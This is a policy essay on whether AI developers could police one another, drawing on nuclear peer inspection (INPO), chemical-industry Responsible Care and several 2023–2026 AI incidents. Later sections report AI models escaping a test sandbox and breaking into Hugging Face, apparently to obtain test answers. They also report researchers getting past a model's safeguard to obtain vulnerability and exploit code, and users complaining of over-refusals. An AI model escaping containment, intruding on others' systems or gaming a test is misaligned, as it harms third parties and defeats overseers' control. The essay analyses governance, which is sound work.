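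On the other hand, restrictions on AI might take longer to arrive. In 1979 the NRC already licensed every commercial reactor in the country, so it could delay all new reactors without a new law. No American agency has that power over AI models. After a disaster, Congress would have to create it, or the president would have to improvise with other powers that can be applied to one company alone, such as the export controls used against Anthropic in June 2026.

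## How nuclear operators came to inspect one another, and why chemical makers did less

After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities began inspecting one another's plants, roughly as the idea of a shared stake predicts. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to find badly run plants and press their owners to improve.

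Until then, each utility had mostly run its reactors on its own. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) was the first detailed history of what changed. Its title echoes a remark by INPO's founding chairman, which Barnett and King quote: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The utilities acted on this shared stake by committing money and staff. Chemical manufacturers said much the same after the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, but the programme they set up was far weaker.

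### How INPO works

INPO inspects every nuclear site in the country about every two years. In 2010 there were 66 sites, where 26 utilities ran 104 reactors. Each inspection team has about 20 people. About a third are permanent inspectors, and another third are on loan from utilities for up to two years. The rest come from other operators for that one inspection, and none of them may work for the utility that owns the plant.

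The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing its findings. Its members watch operators deal with simulated emergencies and look at how managers respond when something goes wrong. They try not to work through a checklist, since a plant can follow every rule and still be careless. The borrowed engineers also see how another company does the job, which may help their own companies even if the inspected plant ignores their advice.

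INPO then grades the site from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but every November its president shows them all to the utilities' chief executives in a private meeting. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* calls this a "forced ranking" from best to worst. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. Other utilities sometimes lend staff to a plant that is doing badly.

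Utilities have a financial reason to want good INPO grades, as well as pride. They insure their plants through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which can look at the grades and charges less for sites with good ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and might lose its insurance. As of 2010, no utility had tried.

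The NRC's power to order reactors to shut down backs up this system. INPO has no such power, but it meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. A utility that ignores INPO therefore risks having the NRC raise the same problem.

INPO also avoids second-order free riding, because utilities pay in advance, according to how many reactors they own, and INPO's own staff confront operators. In 2010 its budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor, and it paid well enough to compete with the utilities for engineers.

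### Pressing a laggard at Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company, which had two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, had an unusually well documented dispute with INPO. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a private letter to a member of the company's board, setting out three years of warnings. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

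INPO's inspectors found declining performance at the plant in December 1984. A year later they gave it a 5, and Pate told the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". The managers were defensive, so Pate sent another letter and then met the top two executives privately. In October 1986 the inspectors returned, found some improvement and improved the grade from 5 to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's investigators heard that nearly every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point. Interviewees described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

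The company now needed the NRC's permission to restart, which gave INPO much more influence. At the chief executive's request, INPO assembled five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. But the company submitted its recovery plan without properly consulting them, and told the NRC that the problems were mainly at the plant, not at head office. Pate told a board committee that any improvements were unlikely to last. INPO gave Peach Bottom another 5 in September. When its team presented more problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

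Pate's January letter called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and noted that nobody at head office seemed to have been held accountable. He asked that copies go beyond the chief executive to every director, the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, all of whom could put pressure on the company. Austin's covering letter accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management but maintained that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that in March the company named a new president and a new head of nuclear operations and announced that its chairman would retire. That August the NRC fined the company $1.25 million, a record at the time, according to the Los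 Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

People in the industry came to regard Peach Bottom as proof of INPO's power. But Pate's own chronology shows that the plant ran for more than a year after getting INPO's lowest grade, which is supposed to lead to a shutdown. It also shows that INPO had raised the grade less than five months before the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Six General Electric engineers, whom the utility had hired to make the operators more professional, tipped off the NRC after complaints to management had failed.

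INPO deserves much of the credit for the executives' removal. Without it, the company might have replaced some operators, reopened the plant and kept the same people in charge. But it took three years, a group of whistleblowers and a government order before pressure from the rest of the industry forced out anyone at the top. The utilities had already been running INPO for five years when the warnings began.

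### Whether INPO made reactors safer

American reactors improved. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, Jim Ellis, then president of INPO, gave the figures in 2010. A typical reactor's output had risen from 63 percent of its maximum in the 1980s to about 91 percent. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average reactor. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

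It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC had tightened its rules and put resident inspectors in every plant. Equipment improved, and from the late 1990s companies that specialised in running reactors bought plants from local utilities. Owners also earn more from a reactor that runs 91 percent of the time, so they had good reason to improve without pressure from their peers. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there are no American reactors outside it to compare with.

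A plant can also have high output without being safe, because its operator can raise output for a while by putting off inspections that require a shutdown. Something like this happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In the autumn of 2001 the NRC wanted the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, to check for cracks at the top of the reactor by the end of the year. The company asked for more time, and the NRC let it run the reactor until February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the thick steel lid, leaving less than half an inch of stainless-steel lining to hold back the high-pressure cooling water.

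The corrosion at Davis-Besse had taken years. INPO's normal schedule would have had it inspect the plant more than once in that time, and the NRC had staff there every day. Nobody was hurt, but the reactor stayed shut for two years. Peer inspection and government regulation both missed the same hole, which is evidence against treating them as independent defences.

INPO probably made reactors safer. A company is likely to fix some problems it would otherwise have left if it knows that experienced engineers are coming and that its competitors' chief executives will see the result. The evidence doesn't show how large the effect was.

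### Responsible Care after Bhopal

Chemical executives drew the same conclusion from Bhopal that utility executives had drawn from Three Mile Island. A vice president of Dow Chemical recalled realising that his company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from somebody else's accident. Canadian manufacturers responded in 1985 with a programme called Responsible Care, which the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted in October 1989.

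Public opinion was a large part of the reason. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that favourable views of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, found them only in industries that citizens and officials thought untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. A bad shared reputation seems to get companies to act together, but not necessarily on safety.

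Every member of the association had to sign up to ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required companies to run certain kinds of programme but set no targets for results, so a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the form, but no outsider had to check it. One board member of the association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

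Companies still faced some peer pressure. Executives from leading companies pressed slower ones at industry meetings, and the association eventually began contacting members that were making little progress and offering help. King and Lenox wanted to know whether this was enough.

They followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. From the companies' compulsory reports of toxic releases, King and Lenox took 246 chemicals and weighted them by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted for as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility with others in the same branch of the industry by calculating

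*E* − (*a* + *b*₁*s* + *b*₂*s*²).

*E* is the facility's weighted emissions in a given year and *s* is its size, measured by number of employees. They estimated *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ separately for each branch and year, so the expression in brackets is what a facility of that size would normally emit. A positive result means the facility emits more than expected for its size.

Companies in Responsible Care tended to be large, well known and dirtier than others in their branch of the industry. In the main analysis, they also improved more slowly than companies outside the program. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that membership didn't make companies clean up any faster.

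The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half overall. After 1990, companies outside the programme cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies that hadn't joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look worse than they were.

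A bigger limitation is that the study measured emissions rather than accidents like Bhopal. Responsible Care had separate codes on process safety and emergency response, and a company could have become much better at preventing explosions without emitting any less. King and Lenox didn't use accidents because serious ones are too rare to show much about any one company.

### Protecting a reputation without improving safety

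Barnett and King studied how chemical accidents affected share prices, not how often accidents happened. After Bhopal, the average accident lowered other chemical companies' share prices more than before, but this effect became negligible once Responsible Care began. The change came from a smaller reaction to accidents at member companies, and it benefited non-members as much as members.

The programme apparently did a lot for the industry's reputation but, judging by King and Lenox's results, nothing measurable for its emissions.

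Barnett and King think the explanation is communication. Responsible Care required companies to tell their neighbours about the risks of a plant and to plan for emergencies with local officials. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. If people already know that a plant sometimes leaks and have met the managers who deal with leaks, another leak will alarm them less. The association also had a "war room" to send experts and information quickly to the scene of an accident.

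That isn't necessarily deceptive. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he hadn't known how much testing and monitoring went on there. If people's fears were exaggerated, correcting them was a benefit. But a tour can be just as reassuring at a plant with a bad safety record if visitors can't tell that the record is bad.

Membership can also hide differences between companies, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Without a common programme, each company would respond to public concern in its own way, and outsiders could learn from the differences. When they all sign the same codes, careless companies look like careful ones. After an accident, a careless company can even cite its membership as evidence that it followed normal practice.

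Barnett and King didn't measure how much companies communicated, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. They checked whether investors were just forgetting Bhopal and found no sign of this. Another possibility is that investors had less to learn from any one accident because the government had begun publishing data on companies' toxic releases shortly before. But that wouldn't easily explain why accidents at member companies became less harmful to other companies than accidents elsewhere.

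If the loss to other companies really fell to almost nothing, so did their commercial reason to press one another on safety. Good public relations and successful lobbying can both weaken that motive.

The programme did get stricter, partly because research showed that it hadn't reduced pollution. By 2000 it was moving towards checks by outsiders, and Barnett and King report that the association later disciplined some members.

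### Why chemical makers did less

King and Lenox, drawing on Rees's work, note that INPO had fewer companies to deal with and that regulation limited competition between them. INPO also had the NRC behind it, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A chemical company didn't need an operating licence from one federal agency that knew its plants in detail. Its competitors would have liked to see its processes, and antitrust law made it risky for them to punish it collectively.

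The choice of organisation mattered too, because one that both oversees companies and advocates for them will be tempted to treat a careless member as a publicity problem. The chemical companies gave the job to a trade association that was originally set up to protect them from harmful regulation and needed to keep its members. INPO isn't allowed to lobby for nuclear power, and Ellis said that it "specifically, legally and philosophically" cannot act as the industry's advocate.

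### What AI developers would be missing

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that voluntary schemes can serve an important function in AI too. INPO's methods suit AI better than nuclear power in one respect, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. These developers could also afford to fund a similar body. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in the equivalent of INPO's entire 2010 budget about every thirteen hours.

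Competition would be a serious problem for peer inspection among AI developers. In 1979 most utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer from one could show another how to run its pumps better without either losing a customer. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers and hire one another's researchers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn things very valuable to OpenAI, and Anthropic would know it. Using permanent inspectors who couldn't work for a developer for some years after leaving would reduce the risk, but the engineers who know the latest systems best wouldn't be the inspectors.

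AI also changes much faster than reactor technology. American reactors came in a small number of designs and stayed in service for decades, so INPO could accumulate good practices. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, raised this difficulty in 2010, when a federal commission was considering an INPO for offshore drilling. He said his industry was always moving to new places and bringing in new technology. AI developers could make the same point with better reason, since a test that was demanding in spring may be useless by autumn.

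No one with access to all the frontier developers' internal records currently grades the companies against one another. Some let outsiders test their models, but each decides what the testers see. In that respect, their voluntary safety frameworks closely resemble Responsible Care. The Frontier Model Forum gives developers a place to meet, but chemical makers had the Chemical Manufacturers Association and still did less than nuclear operators to inspect one another.

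Most importantly, the United States has no equivalent of the NRC for AI. Pate could write to the NRC, which had already closed Peach Bottom and would decide when it reopened. An industry inspector who found something alarming at an AI developer would have no such agency to turn to. Customers and insurers might care, but INPO had an insurer's support at Peach Bottom, and the executives still resisted until after the government had stepped in.

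### Proposals to give an AI industry body legal power

Congress could supply the missing authority. The most detailed version of this idea is in Thomas (2026), *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Its model is FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokers, which Demis Hassabis also wants to imitate. Every brokerage has to join FINRA, which writes rules, inspects members, fines them and can ban them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, can overrule it. FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion.

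Thomas would have Congress create a similar supervising agency for AI and require every company above a certain threshold of, for example, computing power or revenue to join an industry body. He suggests turning the Frontier Model Forum into that body. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and developers would lend staff to help write the technical rules. Small changes to the rules, such as an update to a test, would take effect immediately unless the agency suspended them. Larger changes would need the agency's approval within months.

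In his example, a new model scores above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer then has to run further tests, and if the results are bad it must fix the model or withhold it. If it releases the model anyway, the industry body can suspend it and fine the company. The agency could also have the power to sue if the industry body did nothing.

This would remove much of the free-rider problem, because a developer's American rivals would have to pay for the same safety measures. A supervised body could also agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law, whereas a private club would risk breaking it. Developers would comply to avoid the fines, even if they didn't fear a backlash.

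The obvious danger is that the companies would write rules they all find comfortable. Thomas admits that regulatory capture is a real concern, but argues that the companies already have great influence through lobbying and that public rule-making would at least make it visible. He also thinks compliance costs won't keep newcomers out of a business where a model already costs billions. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither addresses collusion. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen. A group that small could easily agree on tests that none of them expected to fail, and the agency would need very good engineers of its own to notice. Hassabis's plan is safer against collusion because it gives the companies less say over the board and the tests.

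FINRA's record is mixed, since Bernie Madoff ran his enormous fraud among the brokers it oversees. Thomas replies that a dozen AI companies would be much easier to watch than thousands of brokers. That is true of the companies, though not of what goes on inside their models.

Thomas also discusses weaker designs, such as SB-813, a California bill that was pending when he wrote. Under the bill, a state commission would license private organisations to verify AI companies' safety, and companies that took part could get some protection from liability. He objects that participation is voluntary, so the company that most needs checking can stay out.

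Another proposal, which he calls "private governance", would create a shared stake by law. Companies would get a liability shield by joining a private body that the government had certified. If one member's lapse led the government to decertify the body, every member would lose the shield. Each would then have a definite, calculable reason to watch the others, which fear of what Congress might do after a disaster doesn't provide. Thomas objects that some of these bodies would have too few members to create much peer pressure. The threat may also be hard to believe, because a government that depends on these companies might hesitate to strip all of them of protection over one company's mistake.

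Legal powers would make an AI body more like the NRC than like INPO. Plant managers can be fairly open with INPO's inspectors because INPO doesn't fine anyone and keeps its grades private. Engineers at an AI developer would probably be more guarded with a body that could take their model off the market. The nuclear industry deals with this by keeping inspections separate from penalties, and Congress could do the same for AI by giving the penalties to a government agency and the inspections to an industry body that reports only serious, unresolved problems.

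## Whether AI incidents at one company have led to restrictions on others

Governments have restricted AI companies after incidents even though AI has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so there is already some evidence on whether restrictions spread to companies that were not at fault. It is usually harder to show that the incident caused the restrictions.

The four cases here are better evidence about small incidents, which the forum commenter Bucky expected to have little effect, than about a catastrophe. In the first, a robotaxi badly injured one woman, and in the second, many people found sexualised images of themselves online. Nobody was physically hurt in the other two.

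### Cruise and Waymo

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, saying that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials said Cruise had not at first shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report about the accident.

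Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was running similar cars on the same streets and kept its permits. In February 2024 another state regulator put Waymo's application to expand on hold for up to 120 days. It approved the application on 1 March, within five months of the accident, allowing Waymo to carry paying passengers in Los Angeles and further down the San Francisco Peninsula.

The closest thing to spillover from Cruise's October 2023 robotaxi accident was a California law signed in September 2024. It lets police issue notices to the operator when a driverless car breaks traffic rules, and it took effect for every company in July 2026. But robotaxis had been getting in the way of fire engines well before the accident, so the state might have passed the law anyway.

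General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and moved what was left of Cruise into its work on driver assistance. Cruise never resumed driverless rides. Waymo was running driverless taxis in several American cities by February 2026, when it raised $16 billion. Waymo presumably gained from losing its main competitor, as a rival does in the earlier example when only the company responsible is restricted.

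California could single out Cruise because each company held its own permits, and because the complaint was partly about Cruise's honesty, which was no reason to distrust Waymo. The NRC also licensed reactors one at a time, but it held up every new licence after Three Mile Island because the accident had raised doubts about how the whole industry ran its plants. A regulator that found a weakness common to all AI models would have a similar reason to restrict the whole industry.

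### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

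The quickest restrictions applied to Grok alone. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January 2026, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines later that week. All three had restored access by early February, after promises of better safeguards. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general and the European Commission opened their own the same month, under existing laws.

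Other rules covered every image generator, but most of them were on the way before the scandal. Britain's Parliament had voted in 2025 to make it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, using any tool. Ministers brought that part of the law into force only in February 2026, after the scandal. They also repeated a promise, first made in December 2025 shortly before the scandal, to ban tools designed for making such images. The Grok scandal seems to have led British ministers to carry out their existing plans sooner.

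In the United States, President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, seven months before the scandal. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In December 2025 it was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025). In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue over such images, but it had passed a similar bill in 2024, and the new one still needed House approval.

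The European Union is a better example of one company's incident leading to restrictions on others. In 2026 its legislators moved to amend the AI Act to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Grok was an obvious reason for the ban, which would apply to every company that offers such a system in Europe.

Even so, the other companies had little to fear from a law against AI images that undress real people. OpenAI and Google already tried to stop their image generators from making such images, so the law would disrupt their business much less than a delay to their main product would. A rule can therefore apply to a whole industry without giving companies much reason to prevent the incident that prompts it.

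### The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The restrictions of June 2026 were much more expensive, because they kept two developers' best models off the general market.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners who were defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

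On Friday 12 June, a US government directive barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that day. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the directive was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

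The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, to tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints from some users that the model refused basic biology questions after it returned.

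On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models, including the most powerful, Sol, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that officials had asked for the limited release, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It released the models generally on 9 July.

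Anthropic had to obey its directive, whereas OpenAI agreed to a request. A source said the government had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). Critics were unconvinced, including Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who thought the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so it would probably have hesitated to refuse the request.

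### Spillover or a common cause

The government restricted OpenAI two weeks after a safeguard failed at Anthropic, which suggests that the failure led to the restriction. But officials had been worried about models of this kind since early April, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview. If that concern was the reason for both restrictions, OpenAI might have faced one even if Amazon had never found a way past Fable 5's safeguard.

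The order of events supports a common cause. In May, officials were already considering a review of new models before release, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributed the change of mind to Mythos. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on voluntary testing on 21 May, then dropped the plan after last-minute phone calls.

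Trump signed an order on 2 June, ten days before the directive. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives agencies 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework for models with advanced hacking abilities, whichever company makes them. OpenAI finished GPT-5.6 before the framework was ready, so officials improvised something similar.

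A source told Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. This testimony is useful but not conclusive, because the source is anonymous and both OpenAI and the administration had reasons to prefer this account, which makes the company look co-operative and the government consistent.

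The best evidence against spillover is that the government restricted none of the other models on which Anthropic tested the technique. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the weakness that led to the directive was common across the industry. Officials apparently cared about what Mythos could do if its safeguards failed, which is a reason to restrict models as capable as Mythos but not weaker ones.

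In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that applying the directive's standard to all developers would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but the government never did so.

Spillover from the Fable 5 episode probably still played some part. Axios described the request to OpenAI as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued the directive against Anthropic, talked to Sam Altman about GPT-5.6 two days before its limited release. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Officials who had just pulled one model three days after its launch would naturally be keener to settle any concerns about the next one before release. The episode may therefore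 have made the request firmer and OpenAI more willing to accept it, even if some kind of testing was coming anyway.

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic makes its motives harder to judge. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some people in the industry saw the June directive as more punishment, after the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in March. Ball couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The request to OpenAI makes caution somewhat more likely, since a government that only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had no reason to delay its competitor. But officials talked with OpenAI, while they gave Anthropic an order without a detailed explanation, so the quarrel may have affected how harshly they acted.

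Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos Preview spread beyond the company. The model frightened officials because it worked, not because of an accident, and Anthropic had released it only to selected organisations. More careful testing would not have prevented restrictions of this kind. A rival that feared them would have had to persuade Anthropic not to build the model, or to say less about it.

The episode also shows how a restriction on one company can spread to others at that company's request. After the controls ended, Anthropic called for strong rules "applied equally across frontier model developers" and began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the danger of methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic had supported regulation before, but it now also had a commercial reason to, since a restriction puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its competitors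 face it too.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced for the test. The models got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were its own, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on general sale for less than two weeks.

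This incident was more serious than the one at Anthropic. Fable 5 had helped researchers find software flaws in a demonstration, whereas OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. But the government announced no order against OpenAI like the one that had taken Fable 5 off the market, which suggests that restrictions don't depend mainly on how serious an incident is.

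California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The law requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that this covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but did not think the work was finished.

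### Bills after the breach

Several members of Congress proposed rules for every frontier developer within days of the breach, but some of these proposals were already too far along to have been prompted by it.

On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Senator Mark Warner unveiled a package of bills covering tests before release, data centres and help for displaced workers, among other things. Work on a package that broad must have begun before that day. Two days later Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make developers publish safety information, report incidents and accept outside audits. It too came mostly from earlier work. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, traces it to part of a 269-page draft that the two had released seven weeks before, so the breach may have hurried them but didn't give them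 the idea.

The AI Kill Switch Act seems more likely to be a response. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Framework (2026), a newsletter. It would require frontier developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency. An article on Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), explicitly cites the breach and three smaller incidents that Anthropic found in its own tests as reasons for the bill.

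A kill switch probably wouldn't have helped at Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't realize its own test was behind the attack until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to Congress. Unlike California's law, it would probably have applied to OpenAI's breach.

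Campaigners also blamed the industry as a whole. On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders calling for binding federal standards on advanced AI. The coalition cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts as grounds. It accused "leading AI companies" of breaking the public's trust, without distinguishing those that had lost control of a model from those that hadn't. This fits the prediction that people will blame the whole industry for one company's failure, although by September more than one company had disclosed an incident.

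Congress moved more slowly than the campaigners wanted. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

The administration completed its voluntary testing framework in early August, a few weeks after the breach. The timing, which Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, was a coincidence. Trump's order of 2 June had given agencies 60 days, until 1 August. More than a month later, the White House still hadn't published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

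### State and federal inquiries

Investigators can act faster than legislators because they already have the powers they need. Alabama opened an official investigation after the summer's incidents, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*. An investigation can lead to a penalty, but it doesn't restrict anyone by itself.

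In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of a consumer protection inquiry it had begun in the summer. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

Those requests suggest that the incidents were a large part of the reason and that privacy policies had little to do with it, though the requests also cover much more than the Hugging Face breach. More important for the prediction, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, so neither faced the inquiry because of the other's mistake. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.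 If some of those companies had no incidents of their own, the inquiry had begun to spread to them.

A company that receives a subpoena has to spend money and executives' time answering it, but it can keep selling its models in the meantime. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. An FTC settlement usually binds only the company that signs it, but other companies often treat it as a guide to what the commission will tolerate.

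### A voluntary accord with deadlines

The voluntary accord of 29 September reached more companies than any other measure after the breach. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now owned by SpaceX). The companies promised internal controls and independent audits.

The summer's incidents clearly influenced the accord. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), it includes protections against AI gaining access to systems it shouldn't, which is what had happened at OpenAI. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips and was not at fault for the breach, accepted the same terms. This is the closest the case comes to an incident at one company leading to restrictions on another. But the signing also came two weeks after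 Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation from Anthropic and a few weeks before an election, so the breach was only one of several reasons for the president to want a public ceremony about AI safety.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists some that the companies agreed with the White House in early December. By 31 December each company is to set up an internal team to monitor its models' safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have independent board members review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

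Hiring an auditor costs little for companies that already pay outsiders to test their models. The accord could become more demanding if Congress later wrote its terms into law. Until then, it gives the signatories little reason to wish they had prevented the breach at OpenAI.

### What Congress was considering in December

The bills became much tougher in the autumn. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals under consideration on 4 December. All three would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The United States had roughly this kind of regulator for nuclear power in 1979 but does not have one for AI.

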